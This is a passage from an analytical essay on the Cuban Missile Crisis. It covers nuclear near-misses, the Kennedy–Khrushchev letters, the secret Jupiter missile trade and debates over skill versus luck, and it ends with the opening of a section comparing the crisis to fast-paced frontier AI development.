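A much more alarming story, from the American missile base on Okinawa, remains disputed. Tovish (2015), in *The Okinawa Missiles of October*, published the account of John Bordne, a former airman, who said that crews received an order to launch 32 nuclear missiles. He said Captain William Bassett became suspicious, held the launch, and had to restrain a lieutenant who wanted to proceed. Tovish presents the account as still needing confirmation, and Behind the Black's *The okinawa missiles of October* notes that part of it depends on Bordne hearing one side of a telephone call. Ota (2025), in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, takes the claim seriously. But nobody has published a document confirming the order, and a mistaken command to so many crews ought to have left some trace, so the story is best left out of any count of near-misses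 until better evidence appears.

### Sagan's explanation

Sagan collected many of these incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to test two theories about dangerous technology. Some researchers believed that an organisation can operate it safely if its leaders make safety a priority, train people thoroughly, provide backups and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where events follow each other too quickly for anyone to step in. He called these "normal accidents". Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory better explained the near-misses of American nuclear forces, even though their record of never causing an accidental war had seemed to support the first theory.

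The New Jersey radar shows why backups may not be enough. The Air Force added it to close a gap in the warning system, and within days it produced a false warning. The secrecy around American eavesdropping was also a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the people who knew where Maultsby was could not tell him.

The armed forces recorded almost none of their mistakes, which made it difficult to learn from them. The Defense Department's assessment praised "an exemplary degree of professional competence and skill", and the official Air Force history of Maultsby's unit called his flight "100 per cent successful". The investigation McNamara ordered into the flight was still unpublished 46 years later.

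According to Bernstein, nobody in the ExComm dwelled on the likelihood of a catastrophic error, or planned for someone launching a missile by mistake. That is a little harsh on Kennedy, who had tried to limit how the Navy signalled to submarines. But he could only ask about operations he knew of, and he did not know about Maultsby's flight or the Atlas test.

### Five small risks

Even small risks add up if there are several of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crisis produces five incidents and that each has a 3 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others. Each then has a 97 percent chance of ending safely. The chance that all five do is 0.97 multiplied by itself five times, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is

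1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14, or about 14 percent.

Debating the blockade well would not change this combined chance, but the leaders could lower it by reducing the number of incidents. With two incidents instead of five, it would be about 6 percent. McNamara did something like this when he cancelled the sampling flights, though only after one had gone wrong.

The incidents in 1962 were probably correlated, which could make the combined risk smaller or larger. If each still had a 3 percent chance of going wrong but they could only go wrong together, the total would be just 3 percent. But if the first frightened people enough to double the risk of each of the other four to 6 percent, the total would rise to about 24 percent. The second case seems closer to what happened on 27 October. Soviet officers were more likely to take a stray U-2 for a bomber when SAC had dozens of armed bombers in the air, and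 Garbuz and Grechko fired on Anderson partly because the cruise missiles had just moved.

### How close were they?

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945 and found that none had come close to nuclear war. He argues that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons behaved carefully. Radchenko adds that all-out war would still have needed an order from Kennedy or Khrushchev, and he sees no sign in the Soviet records of any intention to authorise a nuclear strike from Cuba. He also thinks historians exaggerate the danger, partly to attract readers and partly because it seems responsible to tell a frightening story.

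Several safeguards did work in October 1962. The strategic missiles apparently needed codes, Malinovsky sent his ban before any invasion could test it, and the New Jersey crew correctly identified the Titan. Shooting down one plane did not start a war, because Kennedy still had to decide how to respond.

But some of the careful behaviour that Tertrais credits was improvised, such as a man driving a car onto a runway. Chatham House argues that individuals have prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Their judgment is reassuring, but their need to ignore procedures is a reason to worry about those procedures.

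Toton and Scouras acknowledge that nobody has assessed how likely the incidents they describe were to escalate. The 3 percent in the calculation above is therefore only a convenient figure, and someone who agrees with Tertrais might choose 0.1 percent. The combined risk of nuclear war from five independent incidents would then be about half a percent.

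## How messages crossed and how the settlement was made

Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters during the crisis, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), and at least one was out of date before Kennedy read it. On 24 October Khrushchev called the quarantine an act of aggression leading towards nuclear war. Kennedy took this to mean the Soviet ships were "coming through", but Khrushchev had already ordered them to turn back.

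### Slow and unreliable channels

The two leaders had no direct line to each other, so they sent messages by several routes at once, including unofficial or secret ones known as back channels.

| Channel | Example | Delay | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter through an embassy | Khrushchev's letter of 26 October | About 12 hours | Events could overtake it |
| Radio broadcast | Khrushchev's messages of 27 and 28 October | Very little | Everyone heard it |
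| United Nations | U Thant's appeal of 24 October | Khrushchev agreed the next day | Neither side had to accept |
| John Scali and Aleksandr Feklisov | Their lunch on 26 October | About 22 hours to the Soviet Foreign Ministry | The Kremlin had not authorised it |
| Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin | Their meeting on 27 October | Overnight | No agreed written record |

U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, suggested that Moscow stop arms shipments for two or three weeks while Washington suspended the quarantine. The Presidium rejected its Foreign Ministry's draft answer in favor of a brief one, "We agree with your proposal." Kennedy refused, because Soviet crews could have gone on building the missile sites. On 25 October U Thant also asked Khrushchev to keep his ships away from the quarantine line. Welch and Blight think this helped Khrushchev save face, since he could agree to a UN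 request without submitting to a blockade he called illegal. The missile carriers had already turned around, so the request mainly gave him a public reason for the retreat. *Unsung Mediator* describes how American and Soviet newspapers praised U Thant at the time, before later histories played down the UN's role.

Scali was a correspondent for ABC News, and Feklisov, who used the name Fomin, was the KGB's chief in Washington. After their lunch, Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had suggested a deal in which Moscow would dismantle its bases under UN supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade. Rusk thought this was the first concrete Soviet offer and sent Scali back that evening to say that it had "real possibilities".

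Feklisov told Moscow that the idea had come from Scali. Fursenko and Naftali (1995), in *Using KGB Documents*, could not establish which man was right, but they found that the Kremlin had not started the exchange. Feklisov wrote his report about five hours after lunch, once he had met Scali again. It reached Moscow at 2:20 p.m. on 27 October. KGB staff took an hour to decipher and summarise it, and it then stayed in their chairman's office for another four hours. It arrived too late to affect either of Khrushchev's letters, although Kennedy believed that Feklisov was speaking for Khrushchev.

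Robert Kennedy's talks with Dobrynin eventually proved more useful, though they started badly. On 23 October he told the ambassador that he had come on his own, not on the president's instructions. Yet in his report to his brother, *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (Robert Kennedy, 1962), he wrote that he had made his points "as you suggested". He also complained that Dobrynin had told him six weeks earlier that Moscow had no intention of putting long-range missiles in Cuba. Each man had therefore told the other something untrue before they had to settle the crisis on 27 October.

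### What the first letter offered

A messenger took Khrushchev's first letter to the US embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time on 26 October. According to the header on the copy in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the State Department passed it to the White House at 9:15 that evening, Washington time.

In the letter, printed in full in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev insists that the weapons in Cuba are defensive. He compares them to a cannon, which an army can use to defend a border or to prepare an attack. He describes the two leaders as pulling on a rope with a knot that they might eventually have to cut. He proposes that Soviet ships carry no more arms to Cuba and that Kennedy promise not to invade or to support an invasion. Then, he says, "the necessity for the presence of our military specialists in Cuba would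 disappear."

In his letter, Khrushchev didn't promise to remove the missiles. Fursenko and Naftali argue that Kennedy's advisers saw an acceptable offer only because they combined the letter with what Scali had told them. The most important term of the supposed Soviet proposal, the removal of the missiles, therefore came from an unauthorised conversation.

They had guessed correctly. Khrushchev had proposed that trade to the Presidium the day before. According to notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he said it would save Cuba for another two or three years and the missiles could come back later if necessary. All his colleagues supported him.

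### Khrushchev raises his price

When the Presidium met on 27 October, Kennedy had not yet answered. Khrushchev now thought the Americans had probably decided against attacking Cuba, though he said nobody could guarantee it. He still wanted to give up the missiles. "I think that we should not be obstinate," he said, according to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. But if the Americans also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "we will end up victorious." He put off the question of whether sending the missiles had been a mistake.

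The Presidium agreed, and Khrushchev dictated a new letter. He dropped the demand about Pakistan but kept the one about Turkey, and for the first time he plainly offered to remove the weapons that Kennedy called offensive. Moscow radio was to broadcast the letter at 5 p.m. This got the message to Washington quickly, but it also made the demand public. Khrushchev had increased his demands before he knew whether Kennedy would accept the earlier, smaller ones.

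The ExComm heard about Khrushchev's new demand from a news report while working on an answer to his first letter. "He didn't really say that, did he?" Sorensen asked. Rusk guessed that Khrushchev had sent the first letter without his colleagues' approval, and the group soon agreed that the second came from the Soviet leadership as a whole. In 1987, Welch and Blight still described it as apparently the work of a committee. The Presidium's notes show that Khrushchev dictated it himself. The advisers hoped to deal with a more moderate Khrushchev whose colleagues had overruled him, but Khrushchev himself had decided to ask for more.

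### The argument over Turkey

Kennedy thought the public offer would be hard to refuse. On tapes that Stern quotes in History News Network, Kennedy tells his advisers that the United States had tried to get the Jupiters out of Turkey the year before because they had little military use. He says the exchange will look like "a very fair trade" to any "rational man". If he bombed Cuba after turning down the offer, he would have to explain why he had gone to war over missiles he did not want.

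President Kennedy's advisers were thinking about the alliance. Nitze reported that the Turks found the idea of a trade "absolutely anathema", and Bundy warned that everyone in the government who dealt with the allies expected real trouble if Washington seemed eager to make one. Robert Kennedy feared that discussing Turkey would ruin any chance of getting Khrushchev to accept the terms of his first letter. After the president asked repeatedly who had been talking to the Turks, Rusk finally admitted, "We've not actually talked with the Turks."

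Kennedy had been considering the trade for a week, and Stevenson had raised it on the first full day of the crisis. In a memorandum described in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, Stevenson urged him to make clear that missile bases anywhere were negotiable "before we start anything". But no working group had turned the idea into a plan. By Saturday Kennedy needed Turkey and NATO to agree, which would take days. He also worried that Khrushchev could keep him talking about Turkey for three days while crews finished the missile sites.

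### Which letter did Kennedy answer?

In the popular version of the story, Robert Kennedy suggested answering the first letter and ignoring the second. People call this the "Trollope ploy", after a plot device in Anthony Trollope's novels in which a woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. Stern calls this story a myth that hid the real bargain, because the president had little hope for the first letter's terms and kept looking for a way to make the trade.

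Kennedy (1962), in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, postpones the demand in Khrushchev's second letter but does not ignore it. He mentions "your second letter which you made public" and offers to discuss arms and relations between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, once work stops on the missile sites. He never names Turkey, and he warns that linking Cuba to European security would prolong the crisis and endanger peace.

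The comparison with Trollope is still partly apt, because Kennedy listed the removal of the weapons among the "key elements" of the first letter, although Khrushchev had offered it clearly only in the second. Kennedy accepted the Soviet promise in the second letter in exchange for what the first letter had asked of the United States. He released his reply to the press that evening, so Khrushchev would not have to wait for the embassy to deliver it.

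### The private promise

After the late-afternoon ExComm meeting, Kennedy took eight advisers into the Oval Office, where Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy tell Dobrynin there could be no public bargain over the Jupiters, but that the president would remove them once the crisis was over. In an account reprinted by the National Security Archive, Bundy says the nine men agreed to tell nobody else. If the Soviets ever mentioned the assurance, it would be void.

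Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy described their conversation very differently. In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, Dobrynin (1962) says he asked about the missiles in Turkey, and Kennedy told him the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. Removing them would take four or five months, and the president could say nothing publicly, because NATO had formally approved the deployment and an announcement would tear the alliance apart. In Dobrynin's account, the Sunday deadline was only a request. Kennedy also gave him a direct telephone number for the White House.

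Three days later, Robert Kennedy wrote in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) that he had refused any exchange. The typed memorandum included a sentence stating that these matters could be resolved satisfactorily in perhaps four or five months, but someone crossed it out by hand.

On 29 October Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that put the understanding in writing. Kennedy returned it the next day. Dobrynin reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) that Kennedy confirmed the promise but said such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career". In his own account, *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (National Security Archive, 1962), Kennedy wrote that he repeated that there could never be a deal and that Dobrynin said he understood.

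Dobrynin's version is more convincing, though he may have wanted to impress Moscow with what he had obtained. Robert Kennedy was writing for the files, and he addressed his denials to Rusk, who had suggested the assurance. Even the crossed-out sentence gives the same number of months as Dobrynin's cable.

Dobrynin's report also became more dramatic when Khrushchev retold it. In his memoirs, Khrushchev remembered Robert Kennedy warning that the army might overthrow the president. In his cable from that night, Dobrynin reported only that some generals were "itching for a fight" and that events might get out of control.

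### A fallback at the United Nations

Kennedy and Rusk prepared another way to make the trade. Rusk arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, to wait for a private signal. If it came, Cordier would ask U Thant to propose that both sides remove their missiles. Kennedy could then accept a plan from the UN instead of a demand from Moscow, and Khrushchev would find it hard to refuse what he had publicly asked for.

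Rusk kept this secret until the crisis's 25th anniversary. The Los Angeles Times headline *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says* (1987) makes the plan sound firmer than it was. By Rusk's account, only he, Kennedy and Cordier knew of it, so neither U Thant nor the Turks had agreed to anything. Kennedy also had yet to decide whether to send the signal. Rusk was the only one of the three still alive when he told the story, but it fits what Kennedy said on the tapes that day. Kennedy probably would have tried the UN before ordering an attack.

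### The decision in Moscow

According to the notes in the University of Maryland's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), Khrushchev opened the Presidium's discussion of Cuba on 28 October by saying that Soviet forces had orders to strike back if attacked and that Moscow would agree to dismantle the missiles. He then dictated the letter to Kennedy.

Dobrynin's report on his meeting with Robert Kennedy appears only later, in the notes of a continued session. This suggests that Khrushchev decided to withdraw before he learned of the promise about the Jupiters. If so, President Kennedy was wrong to predict that Khrushchev would insist on the removal of the missiles in Turkey, and the advisers who wanted to try the first letter's terms were right. But the sequence is uncertain because the notes give no times and list some agenda items out of order. The promise may have made Khrushchev more comfortable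 with a decision he had already made.

Khrushchev announced his acceptance on the radio, and the news reached Washington at nine in the morning. Welch and Blight say that crews began dismantling the sites within three hours. Kennedy released his answer at 4:35 p.m. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), he explains that he is replying to the broadcast because the official text has not yet arrived.

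### What each leader gained, and what the secret cost

Kennedy could tell Americans that he had got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba without giving up a NATO weapon under threat. Khrushchev could say that he had saved Cuba from invasion, and he could tell his colleagues that the Jupiters would go too. Secrecy made the deal easier for Kennedy but kept Khrushchev from publicly claiming credit for the Jupiters' removal. In memoirs published in 1974, Khrushchev called the American promise to remove them symbolic because they were already obsolete.

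According to a US memorandum in the University of Maryland archive, NATO would probably have accepted the removal of the Jupiters fairly soon even without the crisis. But Turkey's generals were reluctant. The National Security Archive reports that the Kennedy administration promised them more military aid and sent a submarine armed with modern Polaris missiles to the port of Izmir. The official who organised the removal did not know the reason for it. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about a month after the latest date Robert Kennedy had estimated.

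The cover story started within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast, when Kennedy telephoned former presidents Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover and told them that Khrushchev had gone back to his earlier terms. When Eisenhower asked whether Moscow had attached other conditions, Kennedy mentioned only the promise not to invade. In December a magazine article quoted an unnamed official as saying that Stevenson had "wanted a Munich" because he would have traded American bases for Cuban ones. According to correspondence described by Portside, the official was Kennedy.

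Schwarz (2013) says in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* that McNamara and Rusk lied to Congress about the trade, and that Vice President Johnson, who became president a year later, was among the advisers who did not know of it. For the next quarter of a century, officials could study a version of the crisis in which Kennedy stood firm and Khrushchev gave in. They learned from it to expect too much from threats and to treat concessions as weakness.

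It is harder to show that keeping the promise secret changed a particular decision. McNamara, Bundy and Rusk all knew about the promise and still supported escalation in Vietnam under Johnson. They did not need the false account to favor a hard line, though it may have made that line easier to defend in public.

### November in Havana

Kennedy and Khrushchev had also settled matters without Castro. The Presidium dictated a letter to him the same day it accepted Kennedy's terms, so he had no chance to object beforehand. Khrushchev had offered UN inspection, but Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba. Kennedy had promised not to invade only if UN arrangements were in place to verify the withdrawal, so Castro's refusal left that condition unmet.

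In their hurried letters, Kennedy and Khrushchev also did not settle which weapons the Soviet Union would remove. Kennedy demanded the removal of weapons "capable of offensive use", and Khrushchev accepted the phrase, though he had argued that almost any weapon could be offensive or defensive. They then spent much of November arguing about the Il-28 bombers. A memorandum published by the Office of the Historian shows that when an American official later asked for the precise language of the "understandings", a colleague had to quote passages from the letters.

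Mikoyan's wife died on the day he arrived in Havana, but he stayed to negotiate, according to the publisher's summary of *The Soviet Cuban Missile Crisis*, a book by his son Sergo. In records of the talks published by Latin American Studies, the Cubans complain that they suffered great political damage just when they were hoping for revolution across Latin America.

The letters had not mentioned the tactical nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union took back once Mikoyan decided that Moscow could not control Castro. The National Security Archive's *Materials from the 40th Anniversary Conference* (2002) traces the change of plan to Cuba's 17 November order to fire on American planes, which Cuba withdrew the next day. It dates the Soviet withdrawal order to 20 November, two days before the Presidium's instructions to Mikoyan. The Soviet Union thus removed the most dangerous weapons left on the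 island because of its quarrel with Cuba, and Kennedy never had to bargain for them.

### The hotline

In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and it opened on 30 August. The hotline was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone people often imagine. Leaders sent written messages, which gave translators an exact text and the recipient time to think.

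The hotline dealt with the delay that had been easiest to fix. Khrushchev's first letter had taken nine or ten hours to reach the White House after the US embassy in Moscow began sending it by telegram, and on 27 and 28 October he broadcast his messages by radio partly because private ones were so slow. With a hotline, he could have sent his demand about Turkey quickly and privately.

But with a faster line, Feklisov's report would still have been held up in the KGB chairman's office, and Kennedy would still not have known that one of his own planes was over Siberia. The line also had no terminal in Havana, and it could not make a promise believable to someone who had already heard false ones.

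## Skill or luck: how much one survived crisis can teach

A few months before the hotline opened, Bundy told the Harvard Club of Boston that the missile crisis had "extraordinary pedagogical importance", according to Commentary's *The Missiles of October*. Kennedy's administration drew conclusions from it about crisis management, military strategy and relations with Moscow. But the right lessons depend on why the crisis ended peacefully, which people who know the evidence well still disagree about.

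### Four verdicts

Schlesinger, Kennedy's aide, wrote that the president's mix of toughness and restraint had "dazzled the world". Bryan Groves, a US Army strategist, makes a more recent case that the crisis was a triumph of management in The Strategy Bridge's *The Importance of Presidential Decision Making*. He credits the ExComm's way of working for the blockade, the reply to Khrushchev's first letter and the private promise about the Jupiters. The first week is his best evidence, because Kennedy began it intending to bomb and his advisers helped change his mind. The Jupiter promise is much weaker support for his case, since most of the ExComm resisted a trade and never heard about the promise. Allison reports for the Belfer Center that Robert Kennedy later recalled the group as bright and dedicated, but said that "if six of them had been President" the world might have blown up. If he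 was right, the result depended heavily on who happened to be president.

Blanton gives more weight to fear. In a 1997 review on the National Security Archive's website, he says that adventurism on both sides caused the crisis, and that it ended only because both leaders would rather risk humiliation than Armageddon. There is good evidence that they retreated out of prudence. Khrushchev was ready to give up the missiles by 25 October, and two days later Kennedy was preparing a way to accept a public trade through the UN. Allison thinks neither man would have considered such concessions until he faced the prospect of helping to kill hundreds of millions of people. If so, the leaders became careful only after they had made the situation extremely dangerous.

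Two well-known Americans attributed the outcome to luck, but they meant nearly opposite things. In 1969 Acheson responded to Robert Kennedy's memoir with an *Esquire* article subtitled "Homage to Plain Dumb Luck". He thought the president had chosen a weak policy and that Khrushchev had unexpectedly given in to it. He also thought the Americans had settled too soon, and said in a remark quoted in The New York Review of Books that while they had the "thumb-screw" on Khrushchev, they should have given it another turn every day.

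McNamara thought both sides were lucky that nobody started a nuclear war by mistake. During the crisis, he feared that a panicky Russian second lieutenant might launch a missile without permission, according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55*. In 1982 he, Dean Rusk and four other former officials published *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. They called the loss of control over events the gravest risk of the crisis, though they were inclined to think that both leaders would have done everything possible to prevent it.

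Ten years later, in Havana, McNamara learned about the tactical nuclear weapons, and his later statements are blunter. "We lucked out," he said. Hatfield's *Luck in War* contrasts this remark with Donald Rumsfeld's view that resolve won the Cold War. According to Bernstein, the near-misses convinced McNamara that nobody can manage such crises, so governments have to avoid them.

In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that scholars and officials who leave luck out of their accounts become overconfident about controlling nuclear crises. The best evidence for his view and McNamara's is the blocked stairway on B-59, which no one had planned as a safeguard. But luck doesn't rule out skill. Commonweal's review of a book on the crisis by the historian Martin Sherwin gives "sheer dumb luck" a large role and still thanks the two leaders.

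Schwarz, relying largely on Stern's work, argues that Kennedy helped create the danger he then escaped. Kennedy had ordered a huge peacetime expansion of American forces and allowed the deployment of Jupiter missiles in Turkey to go ahead. In February 1961 Senator Albert Gore Sr. called the Jupiters a "provocation" in a closed hearing and wondered how Americans would react to Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy said that Khrushchev's move was as if the United States had suddenly put missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamned dangerous". Bundy replied, "Well we did it, Mr. President."

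Kennedy also chose a public confrontation before trying a private one. Bohlen, the expert on the Soviet Union, wrote to him on 18 October that starting with diplomacy would be far safer and would leave other methods available if it failed. Bernstein finds it hard to explain why the advisers rejected this so easily. They feared that diplomacy would lose time, but the same objection applied to the blockade.

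Stern more accurately assigns Kennedy "a substantial share of the responsibility" for the crisis. Schwarz goes too far in saying that Kennedy had "largely created" it, because Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles and to lie about them. Schwarz also calls Kennedy's conduct in settling the crisis reasonable and courageous, which is consistent with blaming him for the policies that led to it. People who study only the thirteen days miss the earlier decisions that might have prevented the crisis.

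### "Between one in three and even"

The best-known estimate of the danger comes secondhand from Sorensen, who wrote in his 1965 book that the odds of the Soviets going "all the way to war" had seemed to Kennedy "somewhere between one out of three and even". In *Framing the Questions*, a chapter on judging nuclear risk, Scouras notes that Sorensen doesn't say when Kennedy made the remark, and that it refers to war, not specifically nuclear war. Scouras thinks a conventional war, perhaps over Berlin, would probably have turned nuclear. Read literally, the remark also leaves out the chance that Kennedy himself would attack first.

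Later writers often leave out these details. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) gives the figure as Kennedy's odds of nuclear war. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same range to historians judging in hindsight. Sorensen is also an imperfect witness. He cut the Jupiter bargain from Robert Kennedy's memoir, and high odds made the president's calm look more impressive.

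*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares several participants' estimates and adds one by Hellman, a Stanford professor who has spent years trying to measure the risk of nuclear war.

| Who | Published | Chance of what | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, according to Sorensen | 1965 | The Soviets going to war | 1 in 3 to even |
| Bundy | 1988 | Nuclear war | Up to 1 in 100 |
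| Dillon | 1989 | A nuclear exchange | No "real risk" |
| Hellman | 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war in a crisis this severe | More than 1 in 10 |

The difference in wording explains only part of the gap between the two estimates. If Kennedy was right that the chance of war was at least one in three, and Bundy was right that the chance of nuclear war was at most one in a hundred, then a war would have had at most about a 3 percent chance of becoming nuclear (0.01 divided by 0.33). That is hard to believe of a war between two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons, so at least one of the estimates was probably far off.

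More documents may not settle which number is right. Scouras says that someone could defend either one, depending on how close they think B-59 came to firing. Hellman, in a separate chapter, suggests that 25 percent would be reasonable for the submarine, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use the torpedo. That estimate is too crude, given how much the witnesses disagree about whether Savitsky's order got past the stairway. Scouras also notes that experts' guesses about nuclear risk tend to cluster around 1 percent and 50 percent, which suggests that intuition can't do much better than "unlikely" or "could go either way". According to Brookings' *How Not to Estimate the Likelihood of Nuclear War*, there is no way to decide between such subjective estimates.

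The disagreement over the size of the risk matters less for policy than for history. Bundy, who gave one of the lowest estimates, added that the risk could be "very small indeed and still much too large for comfort".

### How little a peaceful ending proves

Groves says a leader could get a good outcome without a good decision-making process, but that the chances "are not high". If so, the peaceful outcome in 1962 would be strong evidence that Kennedy's process was good. A simple calculation shows how much this conclusion depends on Groves's assumption.

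Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crisis ends peacefully 95 percent of the time after a good process and 70 percent of the time after a poor one. Before learning how a crisis ended, an observer thinks it equally likely that the process was good or poor. Now imagine 200 such crises, half of each kind. Of the 100 with a good process, 95 end in peace. Of the 100 with a poor one, 70 do. That makes 165 peaceful endings, and 95 of them followed a good process:

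95 ÷ (95 + 70) ≈ 0.58, or about 58 percent.

The observer's confidence that the process was good has risen only from 50 to 58 percent. This calculation uses Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating beliefs. With the same numbers, the observer would need ten crises in a row to end peacefully, all handled in the same way and independent of one another, to become 95 percent sure.

A war would have been much more informative. Five of the good-process crises and 30 of the poor ones end in war, so an observer who saw a war would put the chance of a good process at 5 in 35, or about 14 percent. But no crisis of this kind has ended in nuclear war, so historians have no such case to compare with 1962, and an all-out war might have left few historians or archives to study it.

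Groves's conclusion follows if poor processes nearly always end badly. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the process was good. If poor processes led to peace only 10 percent of the time, a peaceful ending would raise that estimate to about 90 percent. But Khrushchev sent the missiles after a badly flawed process and his country survived too, which is a reason to doubt that poor processes are so dangerous. If the danger was as small as Bundy thought, peace would be almost no evidence of a good process. With a 99 percent chance of peace after a poor process and 99.9 percent after a good one, the observer's estimate would rise from 50 percent to just over 50.2 percent.

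Historians have many of the tapes, so they can study how the Americans made their decisions directly instead of inferring it from the outcome. The calculation shows that the outcome should change their opinion of what they hear very little, though in practice it often has a large effect. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people judge a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew and could reasonably expect.

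*One Step from Nuclear War* (Sherwin, 2012) opens with a scenario in which the president is acutely ill, the "Cuban Missile War" follows, and more than 200 million North Americans die. The scenario makes the bias easier to see, because historians in that world would probably judge the same advisers much more harshly.

Outcome bias can also work in the other direction. A good decision can end badly, and someone determined to call 1962 lucky can dismiss every sensible choice because something else might have gone wrong. *What Are the Odds* (2018) raises the same difficulty for the whole Cold War, since decades of peace are compatible both with deterrence having made nuclear war very unlikely and with the world having survived mainly through good luck.

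### What one case can still show

The events during the crisis provide much more information than the single fact that it ended peacefully. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year without nuclear war to a coin that has landed on tails. A coin that always falls flat at once is probably weighted towards tails, but one that teeters on its edge before landing on tails is a reason to worry.

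He takes a real example from aviation. Before July 2000, no one had died in a crash of the supersonic airliner Concorde. Yet its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal accident, a tyre burst, the tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Engineers could have seen the first two steps of that sequence many times before the accident.

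The comparison with Concorde is limited by the data available. Concorde's engineers had many tyre failures to count and could have used leaks on other aircraft to estimate the chance of a fire, but nobody knows how often firing a nuclear torpedo would lead to general war. Hellman suggests using war games and earlier failures of deterrence, such as the outbreak of war in 1914, in place of the missing data, but both differ from a real nuclear crisis in important ways.

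Even without any probabilities, a single well-documented case can do three things. It can show that a mechanism exists, because historians can trace the steps by which one event led to another. It can reveal a failure that nobody had imagined, such as a submarine captain mistaking a photographer's flashes for gunfire. It can also refute a claim that something is impossible, since one counterexample is enough. By firing on Anderson's U-2, Garbuz and Grechko disproved the claim that disciplined officers would never shoot without approval.

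One case can't show how often any of this happens, or whether it would happen elsewhere. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes scholars' general accounts of such crises that appear to contradict one another. The military historian Eliot Cohen doubted that the Cuban crisis deserved so much study, because its circumstances were unusual. Dobbs answered him in a 2008 report for the United States Institute of Peace. Cohen's doubt is a good reason not to copy Kennedy's tactics, but it is a much weaker objection to using the crisis as a counterexample, because a counterexample doesn't have to be typical.

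The table applies these tests to lessons that people commonly draw from the crisis.

| Lesson | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who both want peace can lose control of their forces | Well supported | It happened to both sides on 27 October |
| Leaders can plan an attack without knowing its worst danger | Well supported | The ExComm discussed invasion unaware of the tactical nuclear warheads |
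| Several days of private argument can change a leader's mind | Well supported | Kennedy moved from bombing to a blockade, and the record shows who influenced him |
| The extra days made the outcome safer | Plausible | An early strike looks worse, but delay let crews finish the missiles |
| Careful group procedure helped prevent war | Plausible | Studies of other decisions support the link; this crisis alone cannot establish it |
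| The secret promise about the Jupiters secured the deal | Plausible | Khrushchev may have decided before he heard of it |
| Firmness makes an opponent back down | Unsupported | Kennedy combined threats with concessions and hid one of them |
| Nuclear superiority decided the outcome | Unsupported | The United States was also stronger around Cuba in conventional forces |
| A skilled leader can keep such a crisis under control | Unsupported | Neither leader knew about several of the most dangerous incidents |
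| Luck decided everything, so choices hardly mattered | Unsupported | Kennedy's choices determined which dangers he faced |

The lesson about nuclear superiority is the hardest to judge. Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and other former officials wrote in 1982 that it had no crucial influence on either government. They had taken part in the decisions, but according to Blanton, McNamara and Bundy were also alarmed at the time by President Ronald Reagan's apparent taste for brinkmanship, so they had a reason to play it down. The historical record can't separate the effects of America's nuclear and conventional advantages, because Khrushchev faced both at once. That would require a similar crisis in which one side had only the nuclear advantage.

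Luck did not decide everything, because the leaders could add to the danger or reduce it. Kennedy did not order an American landing, so the Soviet troops with the Luna rockets never had to decide whether to fire on one.

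## How fast AI development resembles October 1962 and how it differs

A small number of companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, build the most capable AI models and are often called frontier developers. Their models increasingly work as AI agents, carrying out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running software or using websites. AI research includes many such tasks, so developers now use their current models to help build the next ones.

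People who compare AI development to the missile crisis worry that AI could help produce better AI at a growing pace. If that happens, a few leaders could have to make hard safety decisions only months apart, about systems that nobody fully understands.

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it deep access. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which means AI improving AI.

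### Why hard decisions might come close together

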